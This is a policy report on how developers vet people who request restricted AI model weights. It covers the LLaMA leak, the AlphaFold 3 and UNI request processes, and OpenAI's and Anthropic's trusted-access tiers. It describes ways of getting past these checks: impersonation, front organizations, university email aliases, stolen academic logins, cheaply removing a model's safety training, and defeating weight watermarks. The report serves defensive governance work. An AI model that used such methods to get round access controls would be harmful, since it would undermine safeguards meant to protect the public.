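# Vetting researchers who request restricted AI model weights

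## What must a check on a weight requester establish?

Model weights are the numbers in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code that runs them can use the model, alter it and pass it on. Developers share models in two main ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The other way is to let users download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the same distinction between "closed" and "open-weight" models.

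In a gated release, the developer publishes the weights but lets only people whose requests it has approved download them. Getting approved can take very little. On Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, users often get access by agreeing to share a username and email address with the model's author, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), though some models require more information or acceptance of specific terms. A developer that wants the gate to keep anyone out has to vet its requesters, the people or organizations asking for the weights.

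### Why a download matters more than an account

A provider that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, limit their requests, investigate abuse, repair safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the model do not make up for this loss. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

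*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, which no developer could do to weights stored on other people's computers.

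Gated release gives the developer a list of recipients and, usually, a licence. For the more dangerous biological AI tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends a licence that forbids further sharing, and suggests requiring a real signature instead of a click. Such terms may not achieve much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A single recipient can also make the weights available to everyone by posting them online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023.

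Vetting therefore matters more for a download than for an account. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) designed a scheme for biological AI tools with three layers: a research institution vouches for the user, software screens the model's outputs, and the host watches for behaviour that does not fit the user's declared purpose. The second and third layers need a host, so a download leaves only the vouching, with no later check to catch a mistake. Carter and Butchello accordingly ask for stronger evidence about a user who wants the full model than about one who wants API access to the same tool, at every level of risk above the lowest.

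### Should anyone outside receive the weights?

Several groups nevertheless want approved researchers to be able to download some models. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would leave most models open and reserve "verified-access programs" for frontier models (the most capable ones) that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Only credentialed researchers could download these. They cite as precedents dbGaP, a US archive of human genetic data, and UK Biobank, a British collection of health data. In a later essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel add that adapting restricted access from medical databases to AI would take careful new design.

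Developers have begun to take up the idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists "controlled download for approved users" among the options for a model too risky to publish at once. Z.AI handled its GLM-5.3 model a little differently. It had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered API access, and finally published the full weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the developer Thinking Machines, includes a stage at which vetted safety researchers get "white-box" access, meaning they can study the model's internals.

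The case for giving researchers weights is that hosted models do not allow some kinds of research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. (They call hosted models, such as GPT-4, "gated".) Most tests of what a model can do required only sending it prompts and collecting its answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, often required inspecting and changing the numbers inside the model. Some interviewees had dropped research agendas because they could not get suitable access.

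Toh and Jain argue that frontier weights should not leave the developer's control. In their scheme, vetted organizations use the most capable systems through hosted interfaces or access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation. Nobody can revoke a downloaded file, so the scheme rules out both gated and public downloads of frontier weights, though Toh and Jain accept gated downloads for less capable models. Feldman and colleagues reach a similar position on biological tools, saying their scheme can work only if the tools stay hosted. Even Özcan and colleagues wonder whether any tier of openness will be safe for some future models.

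The objection is hard to answer for a model whose misuse could cause mass casualties, because even with better vetting, one wrong approval is enough. It is much weaker where a comparable model is already free to download, since refusing a requester then gains the developer almost nothing. A middle course is the protected infrastructure that Carter and Butchello mention, in which researchers work on the weights but cannot export them. This could serve a good deal of interpretability research while keeping access revocable, if somebody pays for the computing.

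### Five claims in one request

A developer that does hand out weights is relying on five separate claims, whether or not it checks them all:

- Existence: a real person is making the request, and not a program or one of several accounts run by the same operator.
- Identity: that person is the one named on the form.
- Affiliation: the person currently belongs to the stated institution.
- Need: the research requires these weights.
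- Conduct: the requester will neither misuse the weights nor let others have them.

Evidence for one claim about a requester often does little to support the others. A live video call shows that a person exists, but not what their name is. A passport establishes the name, but not who employs them. A working university account is good evidence that its owner holds a post there, but the person using it may be someone else.

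Need is the easiest claim for developers to overlook, because a requester can be honest and still not need the weights. Bucknall and Trager use "minimally sufficient access" to mean the least access that lets a researcher do the work. Somebody who wants to count how often a model answers dangerous questions can usually do so through an API, which the developer can offer instead of a download.

Marta Hallström, a hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, requests a language model's weights to study how safety training changes its internal activity. On a video call, she holds up a passport that matches her face and name. She signs in through her university, which confirms that she works there now. Her grant letter describes the project, and her head of department knows about it. Her method involves altering the model's internal values in the middle of a computation, which the developer's API does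 not permit. The developer now has good evidence of her existence, identity, affiliation and need. These are all facts about the present, and someone other than Hallström, such as the passport office, the university or the funder, keeps a record of most of them.

No document Hallström could produce would prove the claim about conduct, because it concerns what she will do in the future. She may fully intend to guard the file and then store it on a laboratory server that eight colleagues can read. She may move to a company and take a copy with her. Someone may offer her money or threaten her brother. Her past and a signed agreement can improve the odds, since years of careful work with sensitive data make carelessness less likely and the agreement gives her and her university something to lose.

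Proof of identity helps indirectly, because people who can be identified have more reason to behave. Feldman and colleagues see accountability and traceability as the main strength of user checks. Downloads weaken this effect, because if a thousand people hold identical files, a copy on a file-sharing site can't be traced to any one of them. A developer could mark each copy differently. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks in the weights that can identify a copy even after someone has modified it, but they add that an adversary can defeat these marks with some effort.

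### The people a check has to stop

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that AI developers routinely leave their assumptions about adversaries unstated, which makes their risk assessments hard to interpret or compare. Unstated assumptions also make a vetting check hard to assess, because a check that works well against a forger may be useless against an employee with a grudge. Five kinds of adversary cover most of the threats a developer faces from weight requests.

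An impersonator poses as a real researcher, for instance by using a look-alike email address or a stolen password. A lone actor with false credentials claims a post, degree or project that does not exist. A front organization appears legitimate but is set up or used to hide who will really receive the weights. Its registration may be valid and its staff may be real scientists. A genuine researcher who leaks the weights has told the truth about everything except their future conduct, and may leak out of conviction, for money or by accident. A genuine researcher under outside pressure may also have told the truth about their future conduct, before a government, an employer or a criminal group gained leverage over them.

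| Adversary | Existence | Identity | Affiliation | Need | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | True | False | True only of the person imitated | Borrowed or invented | False |
| Lone actor with false credentials | True | True or false | False | Invented | False |
| Front organization | True | Usually true | True, but the body is a cover | Staged, or real but incomplete | False |
| Genuine researcher who leaks | True | True | True | True | False |
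| Genuine researcher under pressure | True | True | True | True | True at first, false later |

The pattern in the table fits the limits that Feldman and colleagues acknowledge in their own scheme. They expect it to deter lone actors, doubt that it can stop a well-resourced state from setting up front institutions, and write that no access control system "fully solves the insider threat problem". More checks on identity and affiliation cannot expose an insider who is a genuine researcher, because that person passes them honestly.

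Zhang describes adversaries by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Organization, money and patience probably matter most for getting past a check. An adversary can forge a letter in an afternoon but needs years to build a front institute with staff and publications. Technical skill matters less, because the person who obtains the weights need not be the person who uses them. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

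### Two errors and four yardsticks

Vetting can approve a requester whom the developer should have refused (a false acceptance) or refuse one whom it should have approved (a false rejection). In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that overly loose access can let unsecured models spread across borders with no way to retract them, and leave decision-makers knowing less about who uses them. They also argue that overly tight access can waste valuable uses, concentrate power over AI and delay safety research. A developer can reverse a false rejection on appeal, but it cannot reverse a false acceptance. However, false rejections fall unevenly. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

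When adversaries are rare, even a fairly accurate check can refuse more honest people than adversaries. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people request a model and ten of them are adversaries. A check that stops nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 5% of honest requesters would produce one false acceptance and about 500 false rejections, or about 55 honest people refused for every adversary stopped.

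The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each approved requester has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, the chance is about 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Keeping out impostors can lower *p* only to the rate at which genuine researchers leak. To reduce the overall risk further, the developer has to approve fewer people or change how recipients hold the weights.

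A programme can compare checks on four measures. The most basic is what the check proves: which of the five claims it supports, and whether the proof holds only for the day of the request or for longer. The second is the money and time needed per applicant, including fees and the time of the reviewer, the requester and anyone who has to sign. The third is resistance to fraud, which is best measured by how much money, skill and time an adversary would need to get past the check, since almost any check will stop someone who makes no effort to evade it. The fourth is capacity, the number of requests a programme can decide in a given time without lowering its standard.

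Even modest schemes involve trade-offs. Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that confirming an email address and an affiliation would burden users little, but Carter and Butchello expect some developers to struggle to maintain even these checks, especially those with little money and high staff turnover. One interviewee wanted a person to judge the information requesters supply, whereas an automated rule might misclassify an unfamiliar institution. A programme that follows this advice will probably turn away fewer honest people, but it will process fewer requests a week.

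## How have developers screened requests for weights?

In May 2022, Meta offered outside researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and had people read the requests. By 26 July, according to Meta (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied and the company had granted access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries. These included about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. Few programmes that release weights have published this much information.

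Meta prioritised applicants who linked to earlier publications, used an email address that matched a university or industrial laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Before sending a download link, staff checked by hand that the information on the form was accurate and consistent. Meta did not say whether staff contacted applicants' institutions, so they may only have compared the form with what they could find online. The licence allowed only non-commercial use.

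Meta received about 375 requests a week and granted about 55 approvals. The 668 approvals equal 15% of the 4,500 requests, but this is not an approval rate, because several people at one university may have counted as a single entity, and many other applicants may still have been waiting as Meta gradually opened access. Meta gave no figures for refusals, waiting times or false applications, so outsiders cannot tell how often its reviewers were wrong.

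### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and again approved applicants case by case. About a week after requests opened, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The weights then spread by torrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central copy to take down. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page.

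Neither CyberScoop nor the two US senators who later wrote to Meta named the leaker. The leaker may have been an approved researcher, or someone who got past the reviewers with a false application, took the files from an approved researcher's computer, or received them from a colleague who saw no harm in sharing. Meta's spokesperson said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could refer to false applicants or to people who downloaded the torrent.

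A stricter identity check would have helped prevent the LLaMA leak only if the leaker had applied under a false identity. The model was also attractive to leak. CyberScoop noted that it matched or beat much larger models on benchmarks, and its smallest version had one twenty-fifth as many parameters as OPT-175B, so far more people had the hardware to run a leaked copy.

In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter of 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. They also asked what safeguards it had used against public dissemination, and whether it had considered offering an API or its own restricted environment instead. The number of approvals matters because one leak among 50 recipients would suggest that Meta chose badly or was very unlucky, while one among 5,000 is roughly what anybody should expect, even from a careful selection.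 The senators wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

Just after the leak, Meta's spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. But in July 2023, Meta stopped choosing recipients by their research credentials. It released the next version, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses to people who filled in a short form and accepted the licence. The leak may not have been the reason, since Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success, according to the senators' letter. But Meta had much less to gain from screening people once a similar model, LLaMA, was widely available through torrents.

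### The AlphaFold 3 form

Google DeepMind screens requests for the weights of AlphaFold 3, a model it developed with Isomorphic Labs to predict the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules. Anyone can download the source code, but the weights are available only from Google. The request form, titled *AlphaFold 3*, has fields for the applicant's name, country of residence, organizational email address and Google account, and for the name, country and website of a non-commercial organization. Applicants whose organization has no website can instead give another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn page or an official company listing.

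Boston University's published instructions for its researchers describe the rest of the process. On the second page of the form, the applicant only has to state whether they will give colleagues at the same organization access to the weights, for example on a shared computing cluster. The applicant then reads the terms and submits the form. Google emails a link to the organizational address, and the applicant signs in with the Google account to download the file.

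An applicant who invents an address at Boston University will therefore never receive the link. For a well-known institution, this is a modest test of affiliation, because the applicant must control a mailbox there. The test is much weaker for an organization unknown to the reviewers, because an adversary could register a domain name and create a LinkedIn page in an afternoon. Google does not say what further checks, if any, its reviewers make. It apparently does not test whether an applicant needs the weights, since none of the fields that Google and Boston University describe concerns the planned research.

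Google's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights limits them to universities, non-profit organizations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies. A university scientist may not use them for research on behalf of a company, and nobody may use the model's output to train a similar structure predictor. These conditions seem intended mainly to protect a commercial product, so Google may not have designed the form to stop dangerous people. The form is good evidence of how a large developer can run a gated release at low cost, but weak evidence of what screening would be enough for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

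Google aims to answer requests within two to three business days, and Boston University tells its researchers to expect to wait between a few hours and a few days. That probably leaves reviewers no time to write to a department and wait for a reply. Google also decides at its "sole discretion", and neither the form nor the university's instructions describe an appeal.

Some applicants are refused because of the email address they enter, not because of doubts about their honesty. Boston University warns faculty and staff who use Outlook that Google will reject them if they enter their university address in the Google account field; they need a separate Gmail address. Students can reportedly use their university address because their mail runs on Gmail. Applicants who haven't read these instructions could easily mistake a refusal for a judgement on their credentials. The university could quickly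 confirm that an applicant works there, but it has no part in the decision, and its computing staff say that they cannot help with the form or intervene after a refusal.

#### One copy for each user

Boston University and the University of Hong Kong both require every AlphaFold 3 user on their computing clusters to request and store a personal copy of the weights. Both say Google's terms require this, and both tell users to answer "No" to the question about sharing. Google's summary of the terms is less strict. It permits sharing within an organization in accordance with the terms, and the question about sharing mentions centrally managed clusters.

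If a cluster administrator requests one copy for everybody, Google vets only the administrator, and the university decides who else can run the model. If each researcher requests a personal copy, Google has a form for every user, but a laboratory of eight people has to fill in eight forms, wait for eight decisions and keep eight copies of the weights, any of which could leak.

Personal copies also make leaks easier to trace. Google puts a unique identifier in each file that links it to the request form, and it may keep records of requests and downloads for an extended period to investigate violations. If someone posted a file online with the identifier intact, Google could find the original request. If a whole university shared one copy, Google could trace it only to the person who requested it. Even with personal copies, Google could not tell from the identifier whether that person leaked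 the file or someone stole it from them, so the identifier is probably most useful for encouraging people to store their files carefully.

### Hugging Face and the UNI model

Smaller developers rarely build their own request system, and many use Hugging Face's. A developer who uploads a model there can require users to request access, and can approve the requests automatically or manually. With automatic approval, users get access as soon as they agree to share their username and email address with the developer, while with manual approval they wait until the developer accepts or rejects the request. The developer can add fields to the request form, such as affiliation, country or intended use. Approval covers only the individual user's account, not their whole organization.

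Automatic approval stops hardly anyone. Manual approval can be as strict as the developer likes, but Hugging Face leaves the developer to assess each request, and the developer may be a small group of academics with limited time to do so.

UNI, a model for analysing microscope images of tissue, requires manual approval for access to its weights. In *Ask for Permission*, a discussion on the model's page, the user alizare95 reported applying with an institutional email address and being rejected within a few hours. alizare95 asked what was wrong, whether they could reapply, and what further information would help. Others said they had been waiting for four days, and in one case about twelve. The developers gave no explanation in the discussion, which alizare95 eventually closed.

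A few complaints cannot show how often UNI's developers refuse requests or how long they usually take, since requesters who got the weights promptly had no reason to post. The developers may have had a good reason for the refusal, but the requester could not tell whether they had left a field blank or the developers doubted their identity, so they could not correct a mistake.

Developers' one argument for saying little is that a detailed explanation helps an adversary write a better application. This is reasonable for signs of fraud, such as an email domain registered last week, but it doesn't apply to ordinary requirements. A developer can publish what evidence it accepts and tell applicants when an item is missing without revealing how it detects forgeries.

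### A committee outside the company

Microsoft let an outside party decide who could get the data and code it withheld from one of its studies. Its researchers had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that got past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. They worked confidentially with partners for ten months on fixes to the software. When they published the study in *Science* in October 2025, they held back some data and code that other scientists would need to repeat the work but that could also help someone evade the screening.

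Researchers who want this material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization. They state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it.

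The scheme covers data and code, not model weights, but much of the comparison still applies because IBBIS, like a developer releasing weights, cannot take back a file once it has sent it. An expert committee can judge whether the proposed research makes sense and requires the material, which the AlphaFold 3 form does not cover. The committee can also use the tiers to approve part of a request. A scientist who wants to understand the method may need only the summaries, while someone testing a new screening program may need the altered sequences. Weights are harder to divide this way, although a developer could offer a smaller version of the model or an API.

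Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The rules provide for declassifying material when the risk subsides and for transferring the programme to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes. UNI's authors, by contrast, handled requests when they had time.

It is unclear how well Microsoft's committee chooses, because Microsoft doesn't report the number of requests or refusals, or how long reviews take. Microsoft writes that the review ensures that only legitimate scientists doing relevant research gain access, but no committee can ensure that. Experts can tell a plausible project from a silly one, but they have no special ability to recognize a stolen identity or predict what an honest applicant will do next year. Demand is probably small, because few people need to repeat one specialized study. Such a committee might comfortably manage ten requests a month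 but would struggle with the 375 a week that Meta received for OPT-175B.

Expert review may well be slow even when there are few requests. The research organization Biohub requires separate approval for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform of biological models, and it says in its *Request for Research Access* that a review may take up to 30 days. That is at least ten times Google's target for AlphaFold 3.

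### What OpenAI and Anthropic require for hosted access

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more detailed criteria than any of the programmes above. Their schemes give approved users hosted access with looser safeguards, so the models refuse fewer requests about biology or computer security. Neither scheme gives anyone weights, so a mistaken approval has less serious consequences for these companies than for a developer running a gated release.

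| Scheme | Who can apply | Main evidence | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Organizations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Photo identity document, and business registration for organizations; description of the security work | No default limit | Two days |
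| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | As above, plus proof of professional security testing | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | As above, plus proof of authority to test critical systems | 25 | None |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* places much of the work on the applicant's institution. The person submitting the form must be authorized to sign for the institution and must report any change in the information. The terms also describe controls against insider threats: channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for such threats and oversees use of the programme. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. Unless it is a government body exempted by law, it must also cover OpenAI's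 costs if a third party brings a claim over use that breaks the terms.

These terms do more than the AlphaFold 3 form to address conduct, because an organization that has named a responsible person and accepted a financial risk has reasons to supervise its staff. However, OpenAI relies largely on the organization's word that the controls exist, and a dishonest organization could falsely claim to have them. An older route, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. A customer relationship gives OpenAI more information about an applicant than a form does, but requiring one excludes laboratories that are not customers.

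Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which is for computer security work, has had three tiers since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems to find weaknesses, and Specialized Access extends this to critical infrastructure such as power grids. Individuals can get only Defense Access. They must present physical photo ID, such as a passport, and take a live selfie if asked.

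Firms applying for Red Team Access can show their professional standing without being well known. A security-testing firm qualifies for consideration if it has one item from a short list, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of these can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers, and has done relevant work in the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Google accepts a LinkedIn page as confirmation that an AlphaFold 3 applicant's organization exists.

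Anthropic also considers factors largely outside an applicant's control. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the legal environment in which an organization operates and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. An honest laboratory can fail on these grounds, which are a rare attempt to deal with genuine researchers who come under pressure. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organization together with the US government. The government has also decided who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

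The tiers have helped with speed, at least in Anthropic's stated targets. In the October version, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days. By early December, the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand had made Red Team reviews take longer. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier than the one they requested receive the lower tier while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, an option that AlphaFold 3 and UNI do not guarantee.

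Only part of this would work for weights. A developer could copy the demand for independently checkable evidence, the named responsible person, the limit on the number of users and the right to reapply. Two of the security controls for Red Team Access, organization-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, would also help to prevent a downloaded file from spreading, although the developer would have to trust the recipient to keep them in place. Both companies' power to withdraw access would be of little use once the weights were downloaded, as would Anthropic's requirement to retain data so that it can monitor use. OpenAI does not expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them to work together with its other safeguards, according to *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its computer-security scheme.

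### When OpenAI's users lost their access

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI decides whom to admit based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen computer security more widely. Approved individuals join a tier named Daybreak Blue, in which some models refuse fewer security-related requests.

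On 19 August 2026, some of these people found that they had lost access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user reported passing verification on 11 August, and another reported having used the service for just a day. Several said they had received no warning and had changed nothing in their accounts. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI had paused some model training the same week over security concerns, but SentiSense found no evidence that the two events were connected.

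OpenAI replied on the forum that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify their identity again. One user reported that Persona, which checks identity documents for OpenAI, had accepted their document but that OpenAI's system still recorded a failure. Another failed three times and could then no longer start the process. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had had access for over a month said they reapplied on OpenAI's instructions and were judged ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

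OpenAI says on its troubleshooting page that it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, and apologizes for the error. The fault may have cancelled valid approvals, or the original check may have let in people who did not meet the requirements, whom OpenAI then removed. In the second case, some of the later refusals may have been correct. The forum posts do not show which happened, because they come only from people who lost access and wanted it back, and OpenAI has not said how many accounts lost access.

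OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, and reapplying does not guarantee approval, even for people who lost access through the company's own mistake. The rule against overrides stops an adversary from talking a helpful employee into granting access, but it also leaves honest applicants with no one to appeal to. OpenAI could keep most of the protection by letting a small, separate team review disputed cases, with no direct contact between the applicant and the person who decides.

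Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required individuals to log in with a physical security key, a small device they must have with them, so a stolen password is no longer enough to use an approved account. For a weight release, a key would protect only the download, and a thief could still copy the file from the researcher's computer afterwards.

If the August fault did let in the wrong people, OpenAI was able to shut them all out and check them again. A developer releasing weights could not do that once the downloads began, so it would need to catch the problem earlier, for instance by delaying downloads for a few days while a person rechecked a sample of the automatic approvals.

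## What does an institutional email or login prove?

An institutional email address is the easiest evidence of affiliation a developer can ask for. Meta's reviewers looked for one in requests for OPT-175B, and Google sends its AlphaFold 3 download link to an organizational address. A developer can also automate the check. The requester types an address, and software compares its domain (the part after the @ sign) with a list of institutional domains. If the domain is on the list, the software sends a message with a link containing a long random code. When somebody opens the link, the developer's server matches the code to the address and marks the address as confirmed. Some mail systems open links automatically to look for malicious software, so a careful developer also makes the requester press a button or type in the code.

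Clicking a confirmation link sent to an email address proves very little unless the developer checks the address against a list of known institutional domains, because anyone can register a domain that resembles a university's and receive mail there. Some domain endings help, since only recognized US institutions can obtain a new .edu domain and Britain has similar rules for .ac.uk. But universities in Germany, France and many other countries use national domains that are open to anyone, so the developer has to list those universities one by one. Honest requesters whose institution is missing from the list will fail the check.

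### What a click leaves open

A successful check proves that someone who could read mail sent to an address at a listed institution opened the link on that date. STM, a publishers' trade association, similarly writes in *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024) that confirmation shows only that the institution has given somebody an inbox. STM still considers this useful because the institution trusted the person enough to let them use its systems and has a record of their activity.

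Checking an institutional email or login does not show what the person does at the institution, because professors, first-year undergraduates, visiting fellows, contractors and retired staff may all have addresses at the same domain. It also does not show that the person still works there, since many universities let people keep a mailbox after they leave. A person can pass the check without anyone at the university knowing about the request. A scientist could, for example, request the weights for use in a private business.

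Two requests from different institutional addresses may come from the same person, because many universities provide aliases, which are extra addresses that deliver to an existing mailbox. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an investigation by Shah and colleagues, who found several cases of people using university aliases to create fraudulent reviewer profiles at AI conferences. The preprint server arXiv decided in 2026 that an institutional address was no longer enough to qualify a new author.

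### What a university login adds

Under federated login, the university confirms the requester's status directly to the developer. When Marta Hallström, the hypothetical postdoctoral researcher, requests weights, the developer's site sends her browser to her university's login page. She enters her password there, so the developer never sees it. The university's server then sends the developer a digitally signed message confirming her status, and the developer's server checks that the signature is the university's.

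The message from an institutional login can include the researcher's name, an identifier and her role, such as staff, student or alumnus. The role lets a developer tell a current employee from a former student who still has a mailbox, which an email check cannot do.

According to STM, universities frequently configure their servers to withhold personal identifiers for privacy reasons, and they do not always release the person's role. The developer may then learn only that somebody with an account at the university has logged in, which is less than an email address usually reveals, since most addresses contain a name. STM also warns that many institutions give accounts to people who are not active academics. A developer should therefore ask for the name, identifier and role, and treat a login without them as incomplete.

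#### The REFEDS levels

How much a login proves also depends on how carefully the university checked the person's identity when it created the account. REFEDS, an international group of organizations that run academic login systems, has an assurance framework that gives universities a standard way to report this. Version 2.0 (REFEDS, 2023) has three ordered levels and a separate claim called "local enterprise".

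| Claim | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|
| Low | The account holder is a real person who controls a contact address or number, but supplied their own name without evidence |
| Medium | The person presented identity evidence that appeared genuine and appeared to belong to them |
| High | The university also checked any security features in the evidence and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists |
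| Local enterprise | The university considers its checks good enough for its own critical systems, such as those holding staff or student records |

REFEDS combines these claims with others in two profiles, Cappuccino and Espresso. Cappuccino requires medium identity assurance and is meant for low-risk research services, while Espresso requires high assurance. Both also require an identifier that belongs to one person and is never reassigned. Such an identifier would help a developer recognize a requester it had already refused, even if they applied again with a different alias.

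The profiles have two gaps that matter for weights. A university that sends no information about a person's role can still claim either profile, so an Espresso login may prove who somebody is without proving that they work or study there. The profiles also do not cover how the person logged in. REFEDS has a separate standard for multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. *What is RAF*, a guide from the European academic networking organization GÉANT, advises services to use the two standards together.

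Many universities cannot yet provide this evidence. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany describes Espresso in its login documentation as "very difficult to achieve". In 2025, the Australian Access Federation allowed its member institutions to send no assurance information while it developed a process for approving the new claims. A developer that insisted on Espresso would probably turn away most honest university researchers. It is more realistic to ask for a role and multi-factor authentication, and to treat the local enterprise claim as extra evidence when a university sends it.

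### When a job ends

An email confirmation from March does not establish a requester's status in September. A federated login checks that status each time the requester signs in, so a university can end someone's access to outside services by closing their account or changing their role, though this can take longer than a developer might expect.

Under REFEDS, a university can claim that its role information is at most 31 days behind its own records, or one working day under a stricter option. That period starts when the university updates its records, which may be well after the person leaves. REFEDS leaves grace periods and late data entry to each institution. It requires the university to change the person's role, but not to close the account.

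Suppose Hallström's contract ends on 30 June, her university lets departing staff keep their status until 30 September, and the personnel office records the change on 14 October. The 31-day rule would allow the login server to list her as staff until 14 November, four and a half months after her last day.

A hosted service can still end a former employee's access after a delay. GitHub, for example, checks every month whether students still qualify for free access to its Copilot programming assistant. A developer that releases weights can only block a former employee's future downloads, so it should ask for a new login immediately before the download, especially if weeks have passed since the request. Later logins are useful mainly for deciding who may receive an updated version.

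### Stolen and resold accounts

An adversary can get past either check with someone else's account. The FBI warned universities about stolen logins in *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (May 2022). Campus Technology's *U.S. Academic Credentials Being Sold On Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (2022) reports that Russian criminal forums were offering logins and remote network access for many US universities, typically for between a few dollars and several thousand. The higher prices were probably for access to whole networks rather than one person's mailbox.

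According to FBI figures reproduced by HSToday, a security news site, investigators found more than 36,000 pairs of .edu addresses and passwords on a public messaging platform in May 2021, though some may have been duplicates. The FBI also reported that in late 2020 a seller offered about 2,000 usernames and passwords from universities in US territories.

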